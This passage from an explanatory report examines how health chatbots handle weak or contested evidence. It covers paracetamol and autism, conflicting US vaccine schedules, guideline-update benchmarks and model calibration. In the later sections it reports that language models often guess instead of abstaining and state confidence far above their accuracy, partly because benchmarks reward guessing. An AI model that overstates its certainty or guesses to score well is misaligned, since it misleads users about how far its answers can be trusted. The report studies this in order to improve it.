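A list of five studies on one side and one on the other is like the debate with unequal numbers of guests. If readers react as those viewers did, a chatbot cannot rely on them to infer the weight of evidence from the number of studies on each side. It should state the conclusion explicitly and explain what is wrong with the weaker evidence.

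The effect of a weight-of-evidence statement also depends on whether the reader trusts scientists. In an experiment on environmental policy described by Gustafson and Rice, telling people that more experts agreed increased support among those with high trust but reduced it among those with low trust, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. Counts of experts are also easy to manipulate. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes a 1995 declaration against the scientific consensus on climate change that had 105 signatories. Many of them worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

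A weight-of-evidence statement also requires someone to judge which side the evidence favors. Language models are unreliable at rating evidence on their own, and a confident statement for the wrong side would do more harm than false balance. Most of the experiments used settled science, which avoided this difficulty. Many questions that people ask chatbots are less settled, because some studies find a real association but there is good reason to doubt what it means.

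### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

Paracetamol, called acetaminophen in the United States and sold there as Tylenol, is a common treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy. Researchers have asked for years whether it increases the child's chance of autism.

Many observational studies have found an association between acetaminophen use in pregnancy and developmental conditions. *A Systematic Review of the Link Between Autism Spectrum Disorder and Acetaminophen* (2022) examined 13 studies and reported that all of them gave similar results, linking such use to autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and other conditions. Alemany, Avella-García and colleagues (2021) also found an association when they pooled six European cohorts in *Prenatal and postnatal exposure to acetaminophen in relation to autism spectrum*.

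The size of the association matters as much as whether it exists. The largest study followed 2,480,797 children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019, about 186,000 of whom had been exposed to paracetamol before birth. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review from April 2026, gives autism rates of 1.42% for the exposed children and 1.33% for the others, a difference of 9 in every 10,000 children. If paracetamol caused the whole difference, there would be one additional child with autism for about every 1,100 women who took it during pregnancy.

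There are good reasons to doubt that paracetamol caused the association with autism. Women take it for fever, infection, migraines or other pain, which may themselves affect the pregnancy. Genes can also create an association. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a review from May 2026, describes a study that scored mothers on their genetic tendency towards ADHD. For each standard deviation increase in the score, the odds of taking paracetamol late in pregnancy rose by 11%. Those mothers also pass their genes to their children, so paracetamol use would be more common in families with ADHD even if the drug had no effect. Something similar could happen with autism.

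A sibling comparison removes much of this problem. Researchers look for mothers who took paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another, and compare the two children. Siblings share about half of their genetic variation and usually grow up in the same home. If paracetamol causes autism, the exposed child should still have a higher risk, but if factors the siblings share explain the association, the difference should shrink or disappear.

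In the Swedish study, the association disappeared when exposed children were compared with their unexposed siblings. Rates of autism were almost the same in both groups, with a confidence interval from roughly 7% lower to 5% higher. Rates of ADHD and intellectual disability were also almost the same.

This doesn't prove that paracetamol has no effect. A 5% higher rate would still mean about 7 extra cases per 10,000 children, not far below the original difference of 9. The Swedish records also identified only about 7.5% of the children as exposed, which seems low for a drug that people can buy without a prescription. If many users were recorded as non-users, the two groups would look more alike than they were. A mother who takes paracetamol in only one pregnancy also usually has a reason, such as an infection, that she did not have in the other. The sibling results therefore make a large effect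 very unlikely but do not rule out a tiny one.

The reviews disagree mainly because they give different weight to these designs. The 2022 review appeared before the Swedish study and treated the agreement among its 13 studies as a strength. But studies that compare different families can all share the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The April 2026 review ranks the sibling studies highest. The May 2026 review takes a middle position, as it reports associations with ADHD but calls for more work on family factors. One study it covers measured traces of paracetamol in umbilical cord blood instead of relying on memory, which makes its findings harder to dismiss. Higher levels were associated with 2.25 to 2.86 times the odds of an ADHD diagnosis. That result concerns only ADHD, comes from a single sample taken at birth, and does not rule out family factors.

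On 22 September 2025, officials at a White House briefing said that acetaminophen in pregnancy may be linked to a higher risk of autism. There were no new trial results or formal guideline revisions at the time. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* describes a study in the *Lancet* that used records from more than 1,600 American hospitals. After the briefing, orders of acetaminophen for pregnant women in emergency rooms were about 10% lower than expected from earlier trends. They were 16% lower in the first month and 20% lower in the third week.

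The study could not prove that the briefing caused the fall, but the timing makes it likely. So does the rise in prescriptions for leucovorin, a drug that officials promoted for autism at the same briefing. Prescriptions of it for children rose to about 71% above the expected level. The researchers did not examine whether women went without treatment or whether anyone's health suffered.

The hedge "may be linked" was accurate in a narrow sense, because some studies do report a link. But listeners could not judge the danger from it, because it left out the size of the association and the sibling results.

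### Three answers to the same question

Suppose a pregnant woman with a fever asks a chatbot whether paracetamol causes autism. A falsely balanced answer might read:

> Experts disagree about whether taking paracetamol in pregnancy is linked to autism. Some studies have found a link, while others have found none. US officials have raised concerns, but many doctors consider paracetamol safe to take in pregnancy. Your doctor can help you decide what is right for you.

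These sentences are all accurate, and a chatbot could find a source for each, but they don't tell the woman that the association is tiny or that it disappears when siblings are compared. She will probably think experts are evenly divided, and may decide to avoid the drug to be safe. Avoiding it is also risky, because a high fever can itself harm a pregnancy.

An overconfident answer has the opposite fault:

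> No. Scientists have proved that paracetamol does not cause autism. It is completely safe throughout pregnancy, and you can ignore anything you have read to the contrary.

This would lead her to a more sensible decision about her fever. However, no study has proved that the effect is zero, and "completely safe" is a claim about far more than autism. If she later reads about the 13 studies in the 2022 review, she may conclude that the chatbot was hiding something and distrust its next answer.

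A weight-of-evidence answer states the conclusion first and then accounts for the disagreement:

> The best evidence suggests that taking paracetamol during pregnancy does not cause autism. Some studies have found slightly more autism in children whose mothers took it. In a Swedish study of about 2.5 million children, 142 in every 10,000 of these children had autism, compared with 133 in every 10,000 others. But when the researchers compared brothers and sisters, the difference disappeared, which suggests that it came from something else, such as the family's genes or the mother's health. Researchers can't rule out a very small effect. A high fever can be harmful in pregnancy, so it makes sense to treat it. It's best to take the lowest dose that works, for as short a time as you need, and to contact your doctor or midwife if the fever doesn't go down. It's also important to ask them before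 switching to ibuprofen.

The absolute risks help even a reader who doubts the sibling results, because they show how small the added risk would be if the link is real. The explanation of the sibling results shows how some careful researchers could find an association and others could find none, without anyone being dishonest or incompetent. Since disagreement makes people doubt the sources, such an explanation may protect trust better than a bare statement that most experts agree, although the experiments on weight of evidence have not compared the two.

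This answer is much longer than the others, and a worried reader may stop after the first sentence. That sentence has to be enough on its own, and "experts are divided" is not. If she wants a short reply, the chatbot can give just the conclusion and the main reason: "The best evidence points to no, because the small link in some studies disappears when researchers compare siblings."

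## Answering when official guidance changes or conflicts

Most people would rather know what health authorities recommend than compare sibling studies themselves, and a chatbot can often answer a hard question by reporting official guidance. But when an authority has changed its advice, or two respected bodies give different advice, the user also needs to know which advice is current and why it changed, because only some changes follow a discovery about the treatment.

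### Three reasons why advice changes

The most familiar reason for official guidance to change is new evidence. For example, reports of blood clots after the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine emerged only once countries were using it. People who hear that advice changed for this reason should think differently about the treatment.

Guidance can also change because experts *judge the same evidence differently*. They may decide that an old trial was weaker than their predecessors thought, or give more weight to side effects or cost. The user then mainly needs to know what the experts now see differently.

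Finally, *the people who decide* may change. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) says the panel shaped national vaccine standards for 60 years. When a panel with new members changes its advice, the public can't tell from the advice alone whether the members have seen new data or simply hold different views.

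These reasons often occur together, so a chatbot may have to give more than one. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* recommends that authorities explain the evidence behind a change and what people should now do differently. It also recommends separating statements about evidence from recommendations, since the same evidence can justify different advice in places with different resources. A chatbot can do the same by presenting "the vaccine prevents most severe cases" as a claim about evidence, and "every child should have it" as a recommendation that also depends on how common the disease is and what the vaccine costs.

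### How a chatbot falls behind

A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff date. Even a change shortly before that date may barely appear in the data, which can contain ten years of pages with the old advice and only a few weeks of pages with the new. Retrieval helps only if the search finds the current page, and an old page may match the question better or have no date. Sometimes no current page exists. AONL's *AAP childhood vaccine schedule diverges from CDC recommendations* cites a study of databases that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, used to update regularly. Nearly half had been paused, including one on COVID-19 vaccination rates.

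*Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tested 24 models on more than 8,000 questions about British public health guidance, points out that advice differs between institutions and countries and changes over time. An up-to-date answer can therefore still be wrong for the user's country.

Vaccine advice is a good test because it contains many exact ages and intervals. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) introduces VaxEval, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines in English, Spanish and Chinese. The study tested seven models in October 2024 and six newer ones in July 2025. Average accuracy in English was 86%. Across all languages, the models correctly answered 93% of questions about common myths, but only 82.5% of those about doses and recommendations.

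The researchers examined 150 of the wrong answers. About half gave general advice that ignored the rules for the particular vaccine. About a third got a specific rule wrong, such as the interval between doses, the right age or who should not have the vaccine. In one case, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over, who need three.

Vaccine schedules change, while myths about vaccines stay much the same from year to year, so outdated knowledge may explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the models did equally badly on basic facts about types of vaccine. VaxEval tested the models before the CDC cut its childhood schedule in January 2026, so anyone repeating the test on American schedules would have to decide whose advice counts as correct.

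### Having the new guideline is not enough

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how models answer when they do have the right document. They collected 1,709 changes between older and newer versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for updated advice. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and applied the change in full.

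| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

For example, a new guideline might lower the starting age for a screening test, but only for people with a family history of the disease. A model that gives everyone the lower age applies the change too broadly.

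Applying a change in full is a strict standard, since an answer can leave out a detail and still be safe. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from Qwen3-4B and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. The middle column is therefore the better guide to harm. In that column, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, was still wrong about one time in 12 when given the new evidence. Stronger models released since then may do better. A real chatbot also has to find the guideline first, which the test did not require.

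Qwen3-4B, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, gave outdated advice more often after some kinds of guideline change than others. Old advice appeared in 3% of its answers when the new guideline only added a recommendation, 9.2% when it restricted who should get a treatment (such as cutting a vaccine schedule from "all children" to "some children"), and 10.7% when it changed the strength or certainty of the advice.

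Telling the model to put the new evidence first helped a little. The share of answers with outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that applied the change in full stayed almost the same. A developer could add a separate check that compares the draft answer with the new guideline, condition by condition, though Zeng and colleagues did not test one.

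### Trust after a reversal

People may lose trust in a source that has to correct itself. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested whether admitting uncertainty in advance reduces this loss of trust. In November 2020, before the results of the real vaccines were widely known, the study asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine.

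Half the participants read that the vaccine was 60% effective, would very likely work for them and would allow restrictions to end. The others read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate and that restrictions might end. Everyone then learned that the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

Before the bad news, the groups were equally trusting and equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each fell 0.34 standard deviations further among people who had read the confident announcement. The final difference in willingness between the groups was smaller and could be due to chance. The true figure was below even the range that the cautious group had read, so admitting uncertainty seems to have helped even though the range was wrong.

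The two announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the more modest promises made the difference. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, tested the effect of the range alone. In the study, 2,165 British adults saw the same estimates of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a range. The range did not clearly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to have the vaccine. When the results turned out worse than estimated but still within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine than those who hadn't.

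*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a fictitious health authority told 800 participants that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. The authority either expressed no uncertainty, expressed uncertainty without a reason, or gave one of two reasons for it: too few people had received the vaccine, or patient records were incomplete. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. Trust fell less when the authority had expressed uncertainty, and giving a reason did not seem to do any harm.

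In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Charlotte Dries, who led the study, called its set-up very artificial. The participants were mostly young and educated. All three experiments used invented vaccine announcements and corrected them soon after, whereas in real life people may have forgotten the original advice by the time it is corrected. The findings agree despite these limitations.

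A chatbot has reason to mention what could change its advice, if something plausibly could. For example, an answer about magnesium might add that the trials so far are small and that a large trial in older adults could change the advice. A user who comes back a year later and gets a different answer will then be less surprised.

### When an authority adds doubt to settled science

Those experiments concerned real uncertainty. In November 2025, by contrast, the CDC added doubt about whether vaccines are linked to autism, a question researchers had studied for decades. Its website had clearly stated that they are not. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the new version said that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

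The statement about not ruling out a link is a poor reason for the change. No study can rule out a tiny effect, so the statement would be true even if vaccines had nothing to do with autism. Like the White House statement on paracetamol, it is narrowly accurate but leaves out the best evidence. The other statement amounts to a claim that earlier officials misjudged the existing research. A chatbot explaining the change should therefore describe it as a new judgement by a government agency under new leadership, and add that most scientists reject it.

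*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in *Science*, tested the effect of the two versions. Of 2,989 American adults, some read the old text, some the new one and some neither. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. They also trusted the agency less and were more open to typical forms of science denial, such as conspiracy theories, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). The participants answered straight after reading, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

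Expressing uncertainty therefore doesn't always protect trust. It seems to help when the doubt is real but harm trust when an authority exaggerates it. A chatbot that copies the new CDC wording would probably have the same effect on its users, even if it quoted the page accurately.

### Two childhood vaccine schedules

The argument over the schedule is less one-sided than the one over autism, because a schedule is a set of recommendations. In January 2026, the CDC reduced the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children to 11. Later that month, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US paediatricians, published its own schedule covering 18. CBS News' *American Academy of Pediatrics releases childhood vaccine recommendations that differ from CDC* compares most of the two lists:

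| Disease | CDC, January 2026 | Academy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, Hib, pneumococcal disease, polio, measles, mumps, rubella, HPV, chickenpox | Recommended | Recommended |
| Hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningococcal disease | High-risk children; other families decide with a doctor | Recommended |
| RSV, a virus that can cause serious lung infections in babies | High-risk children | Recommended |
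| Influenza | Families decide with a doctor | Recommended |
| Rotavirus | No longer recommended for all children | Recommended |

The table shows how much the two bodies still agree on. A chatbot that tells a parent "experts disagree about childhood vaccines" makes the measles vaccine sound disputed, even though both schedules include it. "No longer recommended" is also easy to misread as advice against a vaccine. Parents could still get their children any of these vaccines under the January schedule, and Amanda Kravitz, a paediatrician quoted by CBS News, said insurance should continue to cover them.

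The health department, which oversees the CDC, said the new schedule still protected children from serious diseases while "aligning U.S. guidance with international norms". The schedule was modeled on Denmark's. Countries have good reasons to choose different schedules, so the comparison has some basis, but it works only if the countries are similar in the ways that matter. Techdirt, a news site that strongly opposes the change, cites a Danish official who pointed out that Denmark has free universal health care and fewer serious cases of the diseases it does not vaccinate against.

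The Academy said its schedule was based on disease risks and health care in the United States, and that the CDC had departed from long-standing medical evidence. O'Leary (2026), who chairs the Academy's infectious disease committee, gives the example of rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. Children in other countries may not face the same risk, but in the United States the vaccine has kept thousands of babies out of hospital. AMA's *Pediatric vaccines* notes that the Academy's schedule keeps the CDC's routine recommendations from summer 2025.

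The two sides also criticize each other's process. A department spokesperson told Axios, in *Doctors offer rival childhood vaccine schedule to Trump administration's* (2026), that the Academy was angry because the CDC had removed corporate influence by replacing its vaccine panel. Critics point to the new panel's December 2025 meeting, where it voted to delay the first hepatitis B dose to two months of age for babies whose mothers test negative. AM 920 The Answer's *What are parents to do as doctors clash with Trump administration* reports that CDC specialists were not allowed to present data on hepatitis B or the childhood schedule. That is a good reason to give the vote less weight than a recommendation from a panel that had heard the specialists, though it doesn't prove the vote was wrong.

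The January split came mainly from a change in who decides and a different judgement about which countries the United States should resemble. Neither side's stated reasons rest on a new discovery about the vaccines, but a parent who hears only that "the guidance has been updated" will probably assume that scientists found a problem.

### Where the dispute stands

In March 2026, a federal court blocked the reduced schedule in a case brought by the Academy and other groups, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported. The court ruled on the legal procedure for making such changes, not on which schedule is better for children. The government appealed. In June, the federal vaccine panel still had too few members to vote, according to CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum*.

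President Trump then tried to change the advice by executive order. The August order, as described in Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*, recommended fewer vaccines for most children and called for spacing out the rest. In September, a California judge allowed a separate challenge by a group of states to go ahead, as Law360 reported in *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. The American Public Health Association (APHA) was still fighting the original case in mid-October.

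A chatbot relying on a page from January would have given the reduced schedule as official policy, while one relying on a page from April would have reported that a court had blocked it. Both pages could have come from reliable outlets. When advice changes this quickly, the answer should give the source's date, because few users will open a link to look for it.

### America.gov, a chatbot limited to official sources

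The US government launched the chatbot America.gov on 29 September 2026, promising answers "only from official government sources". The government built it using Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). Limiting answers to official sources helps by keeping out supplement shops and anonymous blogs and by making clear who is responsible for the information.

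A chatbot's answers can be only as good as the official pages it draws on. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist, points out that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. She asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. One expert's spot check is useful, but it is too small to give a reliable error rate.

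The US government's AI chatbot at first contradicted some of Trump's false claims, including the claim that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, though it still corrected him on other subjects, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The facts about the election had not changed. If officials restricted a health answer in the same way, users could not tell the restriction from a change in the science unless the chatbot kept a public record of its changes.

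### Three policies for conflicting advice

When official guidance conflicts, a developer can have a chatbot follow the national authority, follow the weight of evidence, or present both positions with their reasons. The table gives invented answers to an American parent asking in February 2026 whether a baby should have the rotavirus vaccine.

| Policy | Possible answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
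| Follow the national authority | "The CDC no longer recommends it for all children." | The answer changes with the officials, even if the evidence does not |
| Follow the weight of evidence | "Yes. It prevents serious illness in babies." | Someone has to judge the evidence, and the parent doesn't learn the official position |
| Show both with reasons | "Paediatricians recommend it. The CDC stopped doing so in January, to match other countries." | The answer is longer and can suggest an even split |

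Following the national health authority is the simplest policy and usually a good one. Authorities employ people who have read the studies, and their advice affects what schools, pharmacies and insurers do. Following them also keeps the developer from acting as a rival health agency. The policy fails when an authority departs from the evidence, as the CDC did on autism.

Following the weight of evidence protects users from that failure. But models are unreliable at rating evidence, so in practice the developer would have to choose which reviews and professional bodies to trust, and that choice is also open to challenge. Official rules also have practical effects that an answer about evidence alone would miss. Kennedy acknowledged to CBS News that the January schedule required a consultation with a doctor before a child could get a flu vaccine, which a pharmacy could previously give without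 one.

Showing both positions is the most informative policy for recommendations that depend partly on values or local conditions, but it creates false balance on settled facts. The best approach is probably for the chatbot to follow the weight of evidence on factual claims, such as whether vaccines cause autism, and mention the official position only to explain why the user may have heard otherwise. When the disagreement is about what people should do, the chatbot should give both recommendations with reasons and say which has better support. No one has yet compared these policies on real users.

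### A system that looks for conflicting guidelines

*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a chatbot built to show both sides of a known conflict. It answers questions about ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome), a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse. One disputed treatment is graded exercise therapy, which increases a patient's activity in fixed steps.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, reversed its support for the therapy in 2021, citing reports of harm and a lack of evidence for benefit. The German institute IQWiG later found some short-term benefit from related treatments, with low certainty. Both bodies had appraised the same large study, the PACE trial, but judged the evidence differently.

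ARCagent checks for such conflicts using a prepared list of four disputes and each guideline's position on them, rather than relying on the model to notice them. When a question contains a phrase linked to a dispute, the system checks whether the retrieved passages come from guidelines on opposite sides. If so, it instructs the model to report both positions and name their sources. For other questions, it ranks the disputed passages lower so that users don't hear about disagreements that don't concern them.

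ARCagent scored 95.3% on Chen's 1,200 test questions, compared with 91.1% for Grok-4.20, the model it is built on. On questions about conflicting guidelines, ARCagent scored 92.5% and Grok-4.20 scored 87.6%. A small language model did the scoring, which makes the advantage less certain. When three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 answers, they gave Grok-4.20 alone 94.1% and ARCagent 93.6%.

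The printed examples also suggest a modest difference. When asked whether guidelines still recommend graded exercise therapy, both systems answered no and cited NICE. In the discussion, Chen criticises Grok-4.20 for not mentioning NICE's position, but the printed answer does mention it. Only ARCagent's answer included the German review, sensibly placed after the main conclusion.

The registry is a plain text file, so an expert can update it without retraining the model. It would suit the vaccine dispute well, with an entry for each disease giving both positions, their dates and the reasons for them. But someone would have to keep it current, and it can't flag a conflict that nobody has entered.

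### An answer with dates and reasons

Suppose an American parent asks in December 2026 whether a two-month-old still needs the rotavirus vaccine, having heard that the government dropped it. An answer could start with what to do, then explain the change:

> Yes, paediatricians still recommend it. Babies need it early, so it's better not to wait for the dispute over the vaccine schedule to end. In the United States, the vaccine has kept thousands of babies out of hospital. The change you heard about is real. In January 2026, the CDC stopped recommending that all children get this vaccine. The health department said it wanted US advice to match other countries. This was a policy decision, and no new discovery about the vaccine prompted it. The American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed and kept the vaccine on its January 2026 schedule because of the risks the disease poses to children in the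 US. The official position is still in dispute. A federal court blocked the CDC's change in March, saying officials had not followed the proper process. In August, the president signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. The court case was still continuing in October, according to the latest report I found. Your baby's doctor can tell you whether there is any medical reason to avoid the vaccine and confirm that your insurance covers it.

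## Matching the model's stated confidence to its accuracy

The rotavirus answer contains about a dozen claims that a parent could check, and the chatbot could have got any of them wrong. A chatbot could help users judge this model uncertainty by stating how sure it is, but only if it is right more often when it says it is sure.

### Measuring calibration

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

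ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |aₘ − cₘ|

- *nₘ* is the number of answers in band *m*, and *n* is the total number of answers.
- *aₘ* is the share of answers in the band that are correct.
- *cₘ* is the average confidence in the band.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the bands.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 health answers at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
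|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |

The weighted gaps add up to 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10. Most of the error comes from the top band, where users would expect two or three wrong answers and get ten. In the bottom band, the chatbot is slightly underconfident. The gap between overall average confidence (81%) and accuracy (73%) is 8 points, because the underconfidence cancels out some of the overconfidence.

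A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. If this chatbot had attached "73% sure" to all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, but users couldn't tell which answers to check. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts confident errors, wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%. The invented chatbot makes ten. For health questions, this count is probably more important than ECE, since people are least likely to check an answer that sounds certain.

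### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for each token as it writes. In a multiple-choice test, they can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For longer answers, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't look doubtful merely because it is long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.71. This method takes almost no extra computing, but companies don't always release the probabilities. The score can also be too low when a model has learned a fact well but splits its probability between two wordings, such as "about 15 minutes" and "roughly a quarter of an hour".

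Developers can avoid the wording problem by asking the same question many times and counting how many of the answers mean the same thing. If 18 out of 20 agree, the confidence is 90%. This takes many times as much computing, and it measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all 20 answers.

The easiest option is to have the model state its confidence, as a percentage or with a hedge. This works with any chatbot, but the statement is more generated text and may not match other signals of confidence, such as token probabilities. In one of Tahermazandarani and colleagues' experiments, the small model Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities gave 28%, barely above the 25% expected if all four options were equally likely. GPT-4o's figures were much closer, at 86% and 88%, but both were far too high, because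 it chose the correct response only 38% of the time.

### Why models guess

A model that has not learned an answer can still produce a plausible one, and many tests reward it for doing so. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages −0.4 points (0.3 − 0.7), so "I don't know" scores better.

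If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and declining to answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. The developer of a health chatbot could set a high penalty for wrong doses and a lower one for errors that do little harm.

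Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that training may also contribute, because models learn mostly from tasks that have an answer and get little explicit training in when to abstain. They did not test this explanation.

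### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It showed that models with the same accuracy can guess at different rates. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's guessing rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the guessing rate, which the company calls the "hallucination rate", as the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The October figures below come from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "High" and "max" are settings for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

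| Model | Tested | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | November 2026 | 59% |

A low guessing rate doesn't mean a model knows more. The published scores imply that out of every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48 correctly and 2 wrongly, and gave no answer or a partial one to the other 50. Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65 correctly, but it also answered about 17 wrongly, roughly eight times as many as Gemini.

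Which model suits a health chatbot depends on whether the system can search for answers the model does not know. If it can, a refusal is useful because it can trigger a search. For such systems, Jackson and colleagues recommend models that rarely guess. Without search, the more cautious model would leave half of these questions without a full answer.

Guessing rates can fall quickly without a loss of knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

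These rates are for general knowledge and combine six subject areas, including health, law and business. A model might guess less often about medicines than about company accounts. The test questions are also difficult, so questions about common illnesses would expose gaps in a model's knowledge less often than the test does.

### Medical questions with no correct option

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five older models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first asked the questions unchanged, then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted how often the models chose it.

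| Model | Accuracy, normal questions | Stated confidence, normal questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% |

On the normal questions, GPT-5 was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. Mistral-7B was wrong half the time and almost always stated near-total confidence, so its ECE was 0.49.

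When the researchers removed the correct option, every model usually picked a wrong one. GPT-5 did so more often than GPT-4o, but its stated confidence fell further, so it made confident errors on far fewer questions (19%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o). Showing users each model's stated confidence would have given them some warning with GPT-5 and very little with the others.

The experiment probably understates how well the models would do with a real patient whose details are incomplete. The questions still contained all the clinical information, and only the correct option had been removed. "None of these" would have been a reasonable choice for a model that could identify the correct answer, but it wasn't available, and "insufficient information" was not strictly true.

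In another part of the study, the researchers added notes to the normal questions, such as a warning that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy and confidence barely changed, apart from a small fall in GPT-4o-mini's confidence after the strongest warning. Ignoring the notes was reasonable because nothing was missing from the questions, though the researchers count it as a failure to respond to uncertainty. A better test would remove details that matter, such as a patient's age or kidney function, and see whether the model asks for them.

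### Whether hedges carry the confidence

People using a chatbot mostly see words such as "probably" rather than percentages. A model might use these words differently from people and still be informative, as long as each word always went with the same level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

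Researchers measured a model's confidence in each sentence by generating more answers to the same question and calculating the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged the confidence scores of the sentences that used the same hedge. For example, if "probably" appeared in three sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its average would be 0.7. They then measured how far this average was from the model's confidence when it used the same hedge again.

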